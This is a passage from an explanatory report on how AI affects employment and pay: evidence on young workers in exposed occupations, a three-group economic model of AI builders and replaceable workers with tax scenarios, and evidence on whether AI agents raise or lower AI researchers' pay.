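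The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than their peers in the survey data but worse in the ADP data. The Census Bureau changed the survey's weights in 2024, which explains part of the difference. The ADP sample also leans towards large firms, and some junior jobs may have moved to new companies outside it. The 19% is therefore a reasonable guide to white-collar work at larger firms but probably too high for the whole economy.

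### Why other studies find less or more

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found little relation between AI exposure and total employment in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. A follow-up that controlled for other differences between occupations reached the same result. This is compatible with the ADP study because the Yale team looked at workers of all ages, and young people in exposed occupations were about 4% of the ADP sample in 2022. If their employment had kept pace, total employment would be less than 1% higher.

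Massenkoff and McCrory used the same survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, with a method that could detect a difference of about one percentage point. But the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely significant result. Older workers saw no such fall.

Unemployment figures can miss harm to young workers in occupations exposed to AI. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study by Atkinson and Yamco, points out that the survey lists unemployed people under their last job, so a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. The study found that the decline in employment came mainly from young people entering the workforce, whose chance of finding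 an exposed job in their first month had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

In later work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find a new job. Atkinson and Yamco did not find this pattern among the unemployed, but their data stop in September 2025. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, from the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers. Much of the fall is thus due to a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts people without a job most.

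The strongest results come from comparing firms instead of occupations. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés to track 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. The paper counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment barely changed. But firms choose whether to adopt, and one that is already reorganising may be more likely to advertise such a job and to stop hiring juniors. The sharp effect within months of ChatGPT's launch makes this explanation more plausible. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that changes in young workers' employment were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use.

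Two studies of graduates seem to disagree. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren scored college majors' exposure to AI by the jobs that earlier graduates had taken. New graduates from the most exposed majors were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed, and their earnings were 13% lower, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used data for June, July and August 2026 and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

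Both can be right, because a graduate who wanted an analyst's job but works in a shop is still employed. This may also explain why the ADP study found steady pay, because people who got a job exposed to AI earned about what they would have before, while those who didn't earned less in other occupations.

### Call centres

Customer service is among the most exposed occupations. In the ADP data, employment of customer service staff has fallen noticeably among workers up to 30 and grown among older ones. Among stock clerks, who are much less exposed, employment trends barely differ by age, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In Anthropic's stricter measure of exposure, customer service staff rank second, behind computer programmers, and their main tasks increasingly appear in software that companies connect to Claude.

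This pattern fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the fall. The ADP figures follow a fixed group of American firms and cover customer service staff in general, not only those in call centres. In these figures, a firm that moved its support work abroad would look the same as one that replaced its agents with software.

Beginners are losing out here even though an AI assistant helped the newest support agents most in the study described earlier. Higher output per agent can reduce hiring without any layoffs. After a 15% rise, 87 agents can do what 100 did. If 30 of the 100 leave in a normal year, the centre needs to hire only 17 replacements instead of 30, a drop of 43%. If better service brought in 15% more calls, it would still hire 30.

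### Whether students avoid computer science

A weak market for junior programmers could put students off computer science and other exposed subjects. Goldman Sachs, in research described by Fortune (2026), used the American Community Survey to identify the jobs that recent graduates from more than 180 majors took, and scored those jobs by the risk that AI will automate them. It notes that students have usually taken a few years to respond to changes in the job market, because they first have to see how older friends fare and can't easily change major. Publicity about AI may be speeding up that response.

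In *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, did not find that students were avoiding degrees exposed to AI. It suggests that students have little to base their choices on while AI's effect on jobs is so unclear, and that courses may change to teach skills that complement AI.

If fewer people choose computer science, those who graduate in it will face less competition, and their pay could rise even if employers' demand for them does not grow. A later fall in the number of young programmers would then partly reflect students' choices, not just jobs lost to AI.

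### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Much of what experienced workers know is tacit, meaning that they learned it through practice and from colleagues and can't easily write it down. In the ADP data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on such knowledge. Firms that hire fewer beginners also train fewer future experts, and they may do so even if they foresee the shortage.

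Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm $60,000 a year in pay and $10,000 in supervisors' time, and does routine work worth $70,000. The firm breaks even and the trainee learns for free. Then AI can do the routine work for $20,000, so the trainee's work is worth only that much, and the firm loses $50,000 a year on each trainee. The firm could treat this loss as an investment, but a trained accountant can leave for a rival that paid nothing towards the training. The economist Gary Becker argued that workers pay for skills they can use at other firms by accepting lower wages while they learn. Here the trainee's pay would have to fall to $10,000 a year for the firm to break even. Luis Garicano, who has modelled apprenticeships with Luis Rayo, calls this the AI Becker problem.

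The shortage of experts develops slowly. Suppose a profession takes in 100 beginners a year, who need five years to become experts and then work for another 25. It has 2,500 experts. If it takes in only 80 beginners a year from now on, the number of experts stays the same for five years. It then falls by 20 a year, as 80 new experts replace 100 who retire, to 2,300 after 15 years and 2,000 after 30. If each 1% fall in their number raised their pay by 1%, the remaining experts would earn 8% more after 15 years and 20% more after 30. If employers responded to the shortage by hiring more beginners, those beginners would still need five years to become experts.

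All this assumes that AI can't do the experts' work either. If it could do that work within 15 years, the shortage would never raise their pay. AI could also shorten the training, as the AI assistant did for new support agents. With three years of training instead of five, 80 beginners a year would sustain 2,160 experts instead of 2,000.

Experience may already be worth more in occupations exposed to AI. An economist at the Dallas Fed, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that "returns on job experience are increasing in AI-exposed occupations". In the ADP data, starting pay rose slightly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs. This is probably because AI makes experienced people more productive now. A shortage of experts can't be the reason yet, because most of the beginners firms didn't hire after 2022 would still be learning the job. Any gain from a later shortage would add to this.

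## A model of three groups: workers who build AI, workers it replaces, and everyone else

Jackson and Kanik's 2026 model puts workers who build AI, workers it might displace, and everyone else in one economy and calculates all three groups' wages together. Payroll studies follow only the workers AI might displace, and the evidence on researchers' pay follows only those who build it, so neither shows how one group's gain is connected to the other's loss. The model's results are predictions under stated assumptions, not measurements.

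In this model, workers build the AI, and they could be doing other valuable work instead. Many other models of automation treat the new machines as a kind of capital.

### Two sectors and three kinds of worker

One sector makes AI. The other makes everything that people finally buy, which economists call final goods. There are three kinds of worker:

- Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can do just as well.
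- Builders have the skills needed to make AI, but the final goods sector needs them too. A programmer, for example, could work for a lab or a bank.
- Everyone else works only in final goods, on tasks that AI can't do. A nurse might be an example.

Leaving out a constant, the output of final goods is

Y = (R_g + X)^r × B_g^b × E^e

where R_g and B_g are the replaceable workers and builders employed in final goods, E is everyone else and X is the amount of AI. The exponents r, b and e add up to 1. The formula adds R_g and X together because one unit of AI does the work of one replaceable worker. It multiplies the other groups because each makes the others more productive.

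The output of AI is

X = A × R_a^s × B_a^(1−s)

where R_a and B_a are the replaceable workers and builders who make AI. A is now the productivity of AI-making, not of the whole economy. The exponent s measures how much AI-making depends on replaceable workers, such as people who label data. If s is 0, only builders make AI, and each one produces A units, enough to do the work of A replaceable workers.

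### When firms start using AI and when replacement is complete

Firms start using AI when it becomes cheaper than a replaceable worker. If only builders make AI, a unit costs a builder's wage divided by A. If builders earn twice as much as replaceable workers, AI is worth buying once A exceeds 2.

More generally, with R and B as the total numbers of replaceable workers and builders, AI use begins at

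A = (1/c) × [(R × b) / (B × r)]^(1−s)

where c is short for s^s × (1−s)^(1−s), which equals 1 when s is 0. The square bracket is builders' pay divided by replaceable workers' pay before AI arrives.

Replacement is complete when no replaceable workers are left in final goods, which happens at

A = (1/c) × [(R/B) × (r × (1−s) + b) / (r × s)]^(1−s)

By the time replacement is complete, all the replaceable workers have moved into making AI. If s is 0, they can't move, because they are of no use in making AI. The formula then divides by zero, and replacement is never complete. They stay in their old jobs for less and less pay.

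Suppose the exponents r, b and e are all one third and the three groups are the same size. If only builders make AI, firms start using it at A = 1 and never finish replacing workers. If builders and replaceable workers matter equally in making AI, firms start using it at A = 2 and finish replacing workers at about A = 3.46.

### Why the three wages move apart

Let q be the share of final output spent on AI. Between the two thresholds, with competing AI companies, the wages are:

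- replaceable workers: Y × [r − q × (1−s)] / R
- builders: Y × [b + q × (1−s)] / B
- everyone else: Y × e / E

Replaceable workers' pay has to equal the price of AI as long as firms use both. If AI were cheaper, firms would drop workers until wages fell to match. Brito makes the same argument about automation in general in *Automation Does Not Kill Jobs It Increases Inequality*, and expects the pay of the bottom 90% of workers to be tied to automation's marginal cost. Wages also fall at firms that don't automate, because displaced workers compete for jobs there. Jackson and Kanik (2019), in *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*, found effects well beyond the firms that adopt the technology.

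Employers in two sectors compete to hire builders. Builders keep their share b of final output and also receive the fraction 1−s of all spending on AI. The formulas for builders' and replaceable workers' shares of output contain the same term, q × (1−s), with opposite signs, so builders gain exactly the share of output that replaceable workers lose.

Everyone else keeps a fixed share e of output, so their pay rises at the same rate as output. This result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form of the equations. If other inputs were poor substitutes for these workers (an elasticity of substitution below 1), their share would rise as AI became plentiful. The link between replaceable workers' pay and the price of AI holds under any form of the equations, as long as AI can do those workers' jobs equally well.

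### An example in which AI becomes three times as productive

In the simplest case, only builders make AI, each exponent is one third and each group has size 1. AI becomes worth using at A = 1, where output is 1 and each group earns 0.333.

When A rises to 3, one third of the builders move into AI and make one unit of it. Final goods production now uses two units of replaceable work, one done by people and one by AI, and the other two thirds of the builders. Output is the cube root of 2 × 2/3 × 1, or 1.10. One sixth of output pays for AI and goes to the builders who make it. In total, builders earn one half of output (1/3 + 1/6), replaceable workers one sixth (1/3 − 1/6) and everyone else one third.

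| AI productivity | Output | Share spent on AI | Builders' pay | Replaceable workers' pay | Everyone else's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 11% | 0.462 | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 17% | 0.550 | 0.183 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 22% | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 27% | 0.877 | 0.088 | 0.482 |

As A rises from 1 to 3, output and everyone else's pay rise by about 10%, builders' pay rises by 65% and replaceable workers' pay falls by 45%. Replaceable workers lose 0.150 in total, more than the 0.101 the whole economy gains.

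Output grows slowly at first because AI is still a small part of the economy. A 1% improvement in AI raises output by about q%, which is 0.17% when A = 3.

Builders never earn more than twice as much as everyone else in this example, however good AI becomes, because they can gain at most the third of output that replaceable workers used to earn. If builders' skill were scarcer, and they started with 1% of output and replaceable workers with 33%, builders' share could rise up to 34-fold. But all builders in the model are equally good, so it can't explain why a star earns 30 times as much as a colleague.

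The example describes an economy that spends far more on AI than any country does now. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year, roughly a third of 1% of US GDP. That share is only a rough guide to scale, because some of the revenue came from other countries and other companies sell AI too. If q were a third of 1%, the formulas would put replaceable workers' pay about 1% lower and builders' pay about 1% higher. A 1% fall would be too small for the Danish pay study to detect. A 1% rise is tiny compared with what labs have been offering, which suggests that investors' expectations and competition for stars explain much more of researchers' pay than current AI sales do.

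### Whether replaceable workers' pay recovers

If replaceable workers can help make AI, their pay stops falling once replacement is complete. In the version where they are as important as builders in making AI, they then earn a fixed sixth of output, so their pay rises as output grows. Their pay returns to 0.333 when output reaches 2, which requires an AI productivity of about 21, more than ten times the level at which firms started using AI.

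AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, based on prices and bottlenecks. Automation can be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. AI that is slightly better than a worker lowers the worker's pay without making the economy much richer.

Jackson and Kanik also consider AI that can do the replaceable workers' part of AI-making. This changes nothing between the two thresholds. But after final goods production is fully automated, AI keeps replacing workers in AI-making, and the pay gap between builders and replaceable workers widens without limit.

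### Why retraining doesn't narrow the pay ratio

An obvious remedy is to retrain replaceable workers as builders. Economists would normally expect this to narrow the gap, since builders become less scarce and replaceable workers more so. In this model it doesn't. While firms use both AI and replaceable workers, the pay ratio is

builders' pay / replaceable workers' pay = (A × c)^(1/(1−s))

The ratio of a builder's wage to a replaceable worker's wage doesn't depend on how many workers are in each group. If only builders make AI, the ratio is A, the number of units of AI each builder makes. If A is 3, a builder makes three units, each sells for a replaceable worker's wage, and so the builder earns three times that wage. When more people become builders, their pay starts to fall, AI gets cheaper to make, and replaceable workers' pay falls with it.

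Suppose a fifth of the replaceable workers retrain when A is 3:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.101 | 1.173 |
| Builders' pay | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Remaining replaceable workers' pay | 0.183 | 0.178 |
| Everyone else's pay | 0.367 | 0.391 |

Retraining is still worthwhile, because the people who retrain almost triple their pay, from 0.183 to 0.533, and output rises by 6.6%. But those who can't retrain end up slightly worse off, and the ratio of the two wages stays at 3. Both wages fall slightly because the model has a third group, whose work becomes scarcer relative to the rest. In Jackson and Kanik's two-group version, neither wage changes.

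The result holds only between the two thresholds, and retraining moves those thresholds, so enough retraining can narrow the pay gap. In the version where both groups make AI, with A at 3.3, replacement is not quite complete and builders earn 2.7 times as much as replaceable workers. If a fifth of the replaceable workers retrain, the value of A at which replacement is complete falls from 3.46 to 2.83. The final goods sector then employs no replaceable workers, the price of AI no longer sets their pay, and the ratio falls to 2.

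The model also assumes that a retrained worker is as good as any other builder. The earlier evidence on tacit knowledge and slow training suggests that retrained workers would take years to become that good, if they ever did.

### When one company sells all the AI

In the version with a single AI company, that company knows that selling more AI lowers its price and that hiring more builders raises their pay. It therefore makes less. Applying Jackson and Kanik's conditions to the example at A = 3 gives:

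| | Before AI | Competing AI companies | One AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.000 | 1.101 | 1.075 |
| Builders' pay | 0.333 | 0.550 | 0.426 |
| Replaceable workers' pay | 0.333 | 0.183 | 0.243 |
| Everyone else's pay | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.358 |
| AI company's profit | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |

The single company makes about half as much AI as competing companies would. Firms start using AI at the same point but take longer to finish replacing workers. Builders earn 1.8 times as much as replaceable workers instead of three times. Before taxes, replaceable workers are better off under monopoly, as some workers were in the earlier example of a country that buys its AI from abroad.

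Some labs say they have a social mission as well as shareholders. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask whether such a company should price its AI below the profit-maximizing level or deploy it slowly to protect workers. A lower price would raise output and cut replaceable workers' pay, while slower deployment would do the reverse. Which is better depends heavily on whether the government redistributes the gains.

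### Taxing the winners

When A = 3 and AI companies compete, replaceable workers need 0.150 to get back to their old pay. Builders earn 0.550, so a tax of about 27% on their pay raises enough. They keep 0.400, still 20% more than before AI, and everyone else keeps all of their 10% gain. Some people gain and nobody loses, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

The tax has to cover everyone with builders' skills, including the two thirds who still work in final goods. The builders who make AI earn only 0.183 in total, so a tax on them alone would have to take 82% of their pay, and they would move to final goods to avoid it.

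A government might want replaceable workers to share in the growth as well as avoid a loss. In the example, that means taxing builders enough to keep the two groups' pay equal, as it was before AI. At A = 3, this takes a tax of 33%, and each of the three groups ends up with 0.367.

| AI productivity | Tax on builders that restores replaceable workers' old pay | Tax on builders that shares gains equally |
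|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | 29% | 40% |
| 10 | 28% | 45% |
| 100 | 16% | 50% |

The tax that only restores old pay rises to a peak of about 29% and then falls. Replaceable workers can't lose more than the 0.333 they started with, while builders' pay keeps growing, so eventually a smaller percentage covers the loss. The tax that shares gains equally keeps rising because builders' pre-tax lead keeps widening. In this example the rate is half of (1 − 1/A), which approaches 50%. Jackson and Kanik prove the same pattern for an economy with two groups, where both taxes are also higher when there are more replaceable workers per builder.

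Under monopoly, the government can also tax the company's profit. At A = 3, replaceable workers earn 0.091 less than their old pay and the company's profit is only 0.048, so even taking nearly all of it would leave a gap. Jackson and Kanik find that this is generally true when AI is new, because profit grows from almost nothing while workers' losses begin immediately. In their simulation, with two groups and a starting point of 1, a profit tax can cover the whole loss only once A reaches about 5.9.

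Suppose the government restores replaceable workers' old pay and taxes builders to cover any remaining cost. Builders then keep 0.335 under an untaxed monopoly, 0.359 if the government takes half of the profit, and 0.400 if it caps the AI price at the competitive level. Replaceable workers do better under monopoly only when there is no redistribution. With redistribution, they do at least as well under competition, and builders and everyone else do better.

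### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has no chips, data centres or other capital, so when AI companies compete, all income goes to workers. But at Anthropic, compute costs about four times as much as staff. In practice, much of the income assigned to builders in the model would go to the owners of scarce chips. Jackson and Kanik accept this, and suggest treating their tax on builders as a tax on any scarce input to AI.

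That would mean changing what governments tax. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) reports that labour taxes bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue. Without capital in the model, total pay always rises as AI improves, so a tax on pay can always fund the transfer. In models with capital, total pay can stay flat while the economy grows. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which GDP is 32.4% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2%, and total labour income is almost unchanged.

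The model also assumes that nobody changes group, which benefits the "everyone else" group. If a fifth of the replaceable workers moved into that group's jobs at A = 3, pay there would fall from 0.367 to 0.314, below its level before AI. If people moved freely until the two groups earned the same, both would earn 0.231, or 31% less than before AI, while builders would earn 0.693. Output would be about 16% higher than before AI, but only builders would gain.

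Movement of this kind is plausible. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI lowers the expertise people need to enter some occupations and so widens the pool of applicants. Pay in an occupation then rises only if AI's productivity gains outweigh the effect of the larger supply of workers. Jackson and Kanik note that AI could also help replaceable workers by creating new kinds of work, which their model leaves out.

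The tax results assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax. If a 27% tax led builders to work 5% less, the rate needed to restore replaceable workers' pay would rise only slightly, to 28%. But output would be 7% higher than before AI instead of 10%. Builders could also emigrate, and many of the best AI researchers have already moved countries once.

Wages in the model also adjust until everyone has a job. But in the American data so far, young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind, while pay for those with jobs has hardly changed. The harm to replaceable workers may therefore come as fewer openings and longer job searches, and a subsidy paid through wages would miss people who never got hired.

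For AI researchers, the most important assumption is that AI can't do a builder's job, although programmers are already highly exposed to AI. In the example, if AI learned to do a single builder's work, that builder's pay would fall from 0.550 to 0.183.

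## What happens to researchers' pay if AI does the research

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the people who build AI get richer because AI can't do their job. AI agents now do a growing part of that job, which some predict will raise researchers' pay and others predict will lower it.

### Leverage or copying

The first prediction is that AI gives the best researchers leverage. Epoch AI expects their pay to keep rising. The argument has four steps:

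1. Agents take over the coding and the running of experiments.
2. Deciding what to try and interpreting the results stay with people, and few people are very good at either.
3. Someone with good judgement can direct much more work than before, so a small edge in judgement affects more output.
4. Labs bid against each other for these people.

Epoch AI thinks people with deep research intuition and years of experience as research managers will gain most, and that even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire them.

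The opposing prediction is that AI copies the skill itself:

1. AI comes to match good researchers at judgement as well as coding.
2. A lab can run as many copies as it has chips for, while a top researcher takes many years to train.
3. No lab will pay a person much more than it costs to run an equally good copy.
4. The extra pay that came from being scarce disappears.

Economists call that extra pay a scarcity rent. Good farmland earns one because nobody can make more of it.

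Researcher A from the earlier example earned $45 million because a rival lab with a $4 billion compute budget would have paid that much. In the table, the rival has different options, and each percentage is how much more productive that option would make the rival's compute.

| Case | A adds | Best alternative adds | Cost of the alternative | A's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3% | 2% (B) | $5m | $45m |
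| Agents double what each person adds | 6% | 4% (B) | $5m | $85m |
| An AI is nearly as good as A | 3% | 2.5% (AI) | $1m | $21m |
| An AI is as good as A | 3% | 3% (AI) | $1m | $1m |

In the third row, A is still better than any AI, yet A's pay has fallen by more than half. Copying can therefore lower top researchers' pay before it replaces them. This happens only if the rival has the AI too, because if only A's employer had it, the rival would still bid $45 million.

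### An economy of coders, writers and coordinators

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) works through the copying argument in a model of firms where human expertise is in fixed supply, while anyone can copy AI expertise at the cost of compute. The example economy has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are better at helping others work together, with a coordination score of 0.97 against 0.75 for everyone else.

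A firm's skill is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, so a low score in either pulls it down. A coder working alone has a skill of 1.8, while a coder and a writer together average 5 at each task and so have a skill of 5. When writers join the economy, coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although no coder has become better at coding.

Size matters as well. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but it loses more in meetings and handoffs. If c is the average coordination score, output per person is highest at

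best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

With specialists only, c is 0.75 and the best team size is six. Adding a coordinator raises the best size to seven and total output from 82.7 to 91.0. The coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 for working alone.

Now any firm can run copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each, in the same unit as the wages in the table. A person who doesn't work gets 0.25.

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
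|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, everyone keeps their job. Under the model's formula, seven copies of an average AI produce about 5 units each, while each member of a mixed human team produces 13. The copies share the same strengths and weaknesses, so a firm gains nothing by mixing them. People still earn less because the AI's output lowers the price of what they sell.

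In the third row, coordinators earn more than specialists because they raise the output of very capable AI copies. This supports part of the leverage prediction, since managing agents becomes the scarcer skill. But coordinators' pay is still 80% lower than before AI, so even the best-paid people may not be paid well.

Coordinators lose their advantage once AI coordinates better than people. When c is above 1, the formula no longer gives a best firm size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. One giant AI firm then takes over the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs because the copies can work without them. Specialists keep working in a small niche market. If AI is better at everything, no coordinators have work, but specialists can still find jobs at wages low enough to compete with the cost of compute. Imas and colleagues consider only the point where AI first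 becomes that good, not what happens if it keeps improving.

Research managers resemble the coordinators, so the leverage prediction depends on people managing AI agents better than agents manage themselves, which people seem to do for now. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because the agents lost information when passing work to each other. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

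The change could also come suddenly. In one variant, only AI's coordination improves, and when it reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms undercut the human teams and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. In another, people can earn 1 outside these firms and AI's coding and writing skills improve gradually, so a mixed firm cuts its specialists little by little, from 4.58 to none.

Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not empirical forecasts. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the order in which groups lose out is more informative than the size of any pay cut.

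### What agents already do at OpenAI

Which prediction applies depends on how much of a researcher's job AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents were doing more in every phase, but very little of their output was high-level planning.

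In a November follow-up with the same title, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the tasks researchers gave them without any help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures probably measure building and running more than planning, because agents did so little high-level planning. They cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure what share of the whole job agents could do. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out.

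AI's contribution to research ideas is harder to count. OpenAI's interviewees said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Although they still complained about agents' research judgement, one researcher had "no confidence" that their own ideas would stay better than the agents'.

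### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on the judgement that, under the leverage prediction, people would still supply. The models worked on eight research problems, such as how to select training data or fine-tune a model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

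At least two human experts tried each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt became the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach comparable results, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

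If this held for a lab's whole compute budget, it would matter far more than A's advantage of one percentage point over B. But there are reasons to think it doesn't yet:

- The problems ran on one chip and gave quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Only the AI had to work without the scores, and with four problems the drop could be chance.
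- The study put experts' time at $119 an hour, or about $250,000 a year. That is a quarter of the reported pay of an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab, so the experts may not have been as good as the people labs pay most.
- Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. The strongest human attempts measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

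None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result does not show a human advantage.

TasteVal tests whether a model can design experiments and analyse their results, but it supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. Choosing problems is the part of the job with the least evidence of automation, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck. If top researchers earn their premium by deciding what to work on, the leverage prediction can still be right, but if they earn it mainly by designing good experiments, AI may already have begun to copy that skill.

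### Mathematicians and scientists

Other fields give an idea of how the two predictions might play out. AI may be closest to copying researchers' work in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

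Finding mistakes like these still takes work. But a mathematician can often check a proof without a laboratory, and computers can check many proofs, so AI can do more of the job from start to finish.

In laboratory science, experiments limit what copying AI can achieve. A biologist with twice as many ideas still has to grow the cells, so choosing which ideas to test matters more.

AI research falls in between, because its experiments are software but need scarce chips. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week building and running experiments and 10 hours deciding which ones to run. If agents take over the 30 hours, the researcher has time to direct four times as many projects, but the lab needs four times the compute to run them. Without that compute, the researcher can only use the extra hours to choose the same number of experiments more carefully. The leverage prediction is therefore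 stronger at labs whose compute is growing fast.

People also still check what AI gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. They usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific research question, but often asked AI what to investigate when exploring new directions. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there, and everyone in the sample had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

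### Why junior and top researchers could fare differently

Junior researchers do much of the building and running, which agents can take over under either prediction. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

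OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. The question was hypothetical, and people may find it easier to give up colleagues' jobs than their own.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI could already save money by replacing some researchers with AI agents, if the smaller team got as much done. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI's figure for an ordinary frontier-lab researcher's pay is $1 million a year. At that rate, a team of ten that lost four people would save $1 million over three months, and agents for the other six would cost $900,000. The agents cost OpenAI less than list price, so it would save more than the $100,000 difference.

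Top researchers have more protection, because their work includes choosing problems, judging other people's results and deciding which projects get the chips. If labs hire fewer juniors, they will also train fewer people to do this work, which would make today's top researchers scarcer. Under the copying prediction, this scarcity would raise their pay little, because AI would do the work instead.

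Some junior researchers could gain, because a team of agents lets them run experiments that once needed senior colleagues' support, and so they may get to practise judgement earlier. Labs also still pay a lot for promising beginners, such as the Chinese interns on 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. The labs may be trying to hire people who will be good at directing agents, or they may be competing for people who might become stars.

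### Pay data that would tell the predictions apart

Top researchers' pay should grow faster than labs' compute budgets if AI gives them more leverage, but grow more slowly or fall if AI copies what they do. A rise in top pay alone would not show which is happening, because the superstar effect already makes pay rise when compute budgets grow.

| What to measure | Leverage | Copying |
|---|---|---|
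| Junior hiring | Falls | Falls |
| Gap between top and ordinary researchers | Widens | May widen at first, then narrows |
| Top pay relative to compute budgets | Rises | Falls |
| Premium for designing good experiments | Rises | Falls, probably before the premium for choosing problems |

The first two rows are poor tests because both predictions can imply the same results for years. AI is likely to match ordinary researchers before it matches the best, so ordinary researchers' pay would fall first and the pay gap would widen, even if copying eventually lowered everyone's pay.

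The best data on the market price of research skill would be new offers to researchers who change labs, with shares counted at their value when granted, along with each bidder's compute budget. Total earnings would be misleading, because a researcher who joined Anthropic in early 2025 has become much richer since then without anyone offering a higher salary. Existing four-year grants would also keep paying out after the market price had fallen. No public dataset records all of this.

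Even good pay data might give little warning of a fall in researchers' pay. In the sudden case Imas and colleagues describe, specialists earn more than they could elsewhere until AI-only firms become cheaper, then lose the extra pay and their jobs at the same time. Comparing labs' spending on research agents with their spending on research staff might give an earlier signal. At OpenAI in October, the median researcher's agents cost, at list prices, about 60 cents for every dollar an ordinary frontier-lab researcher earns.

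## Wages and capital income if AI can do most work

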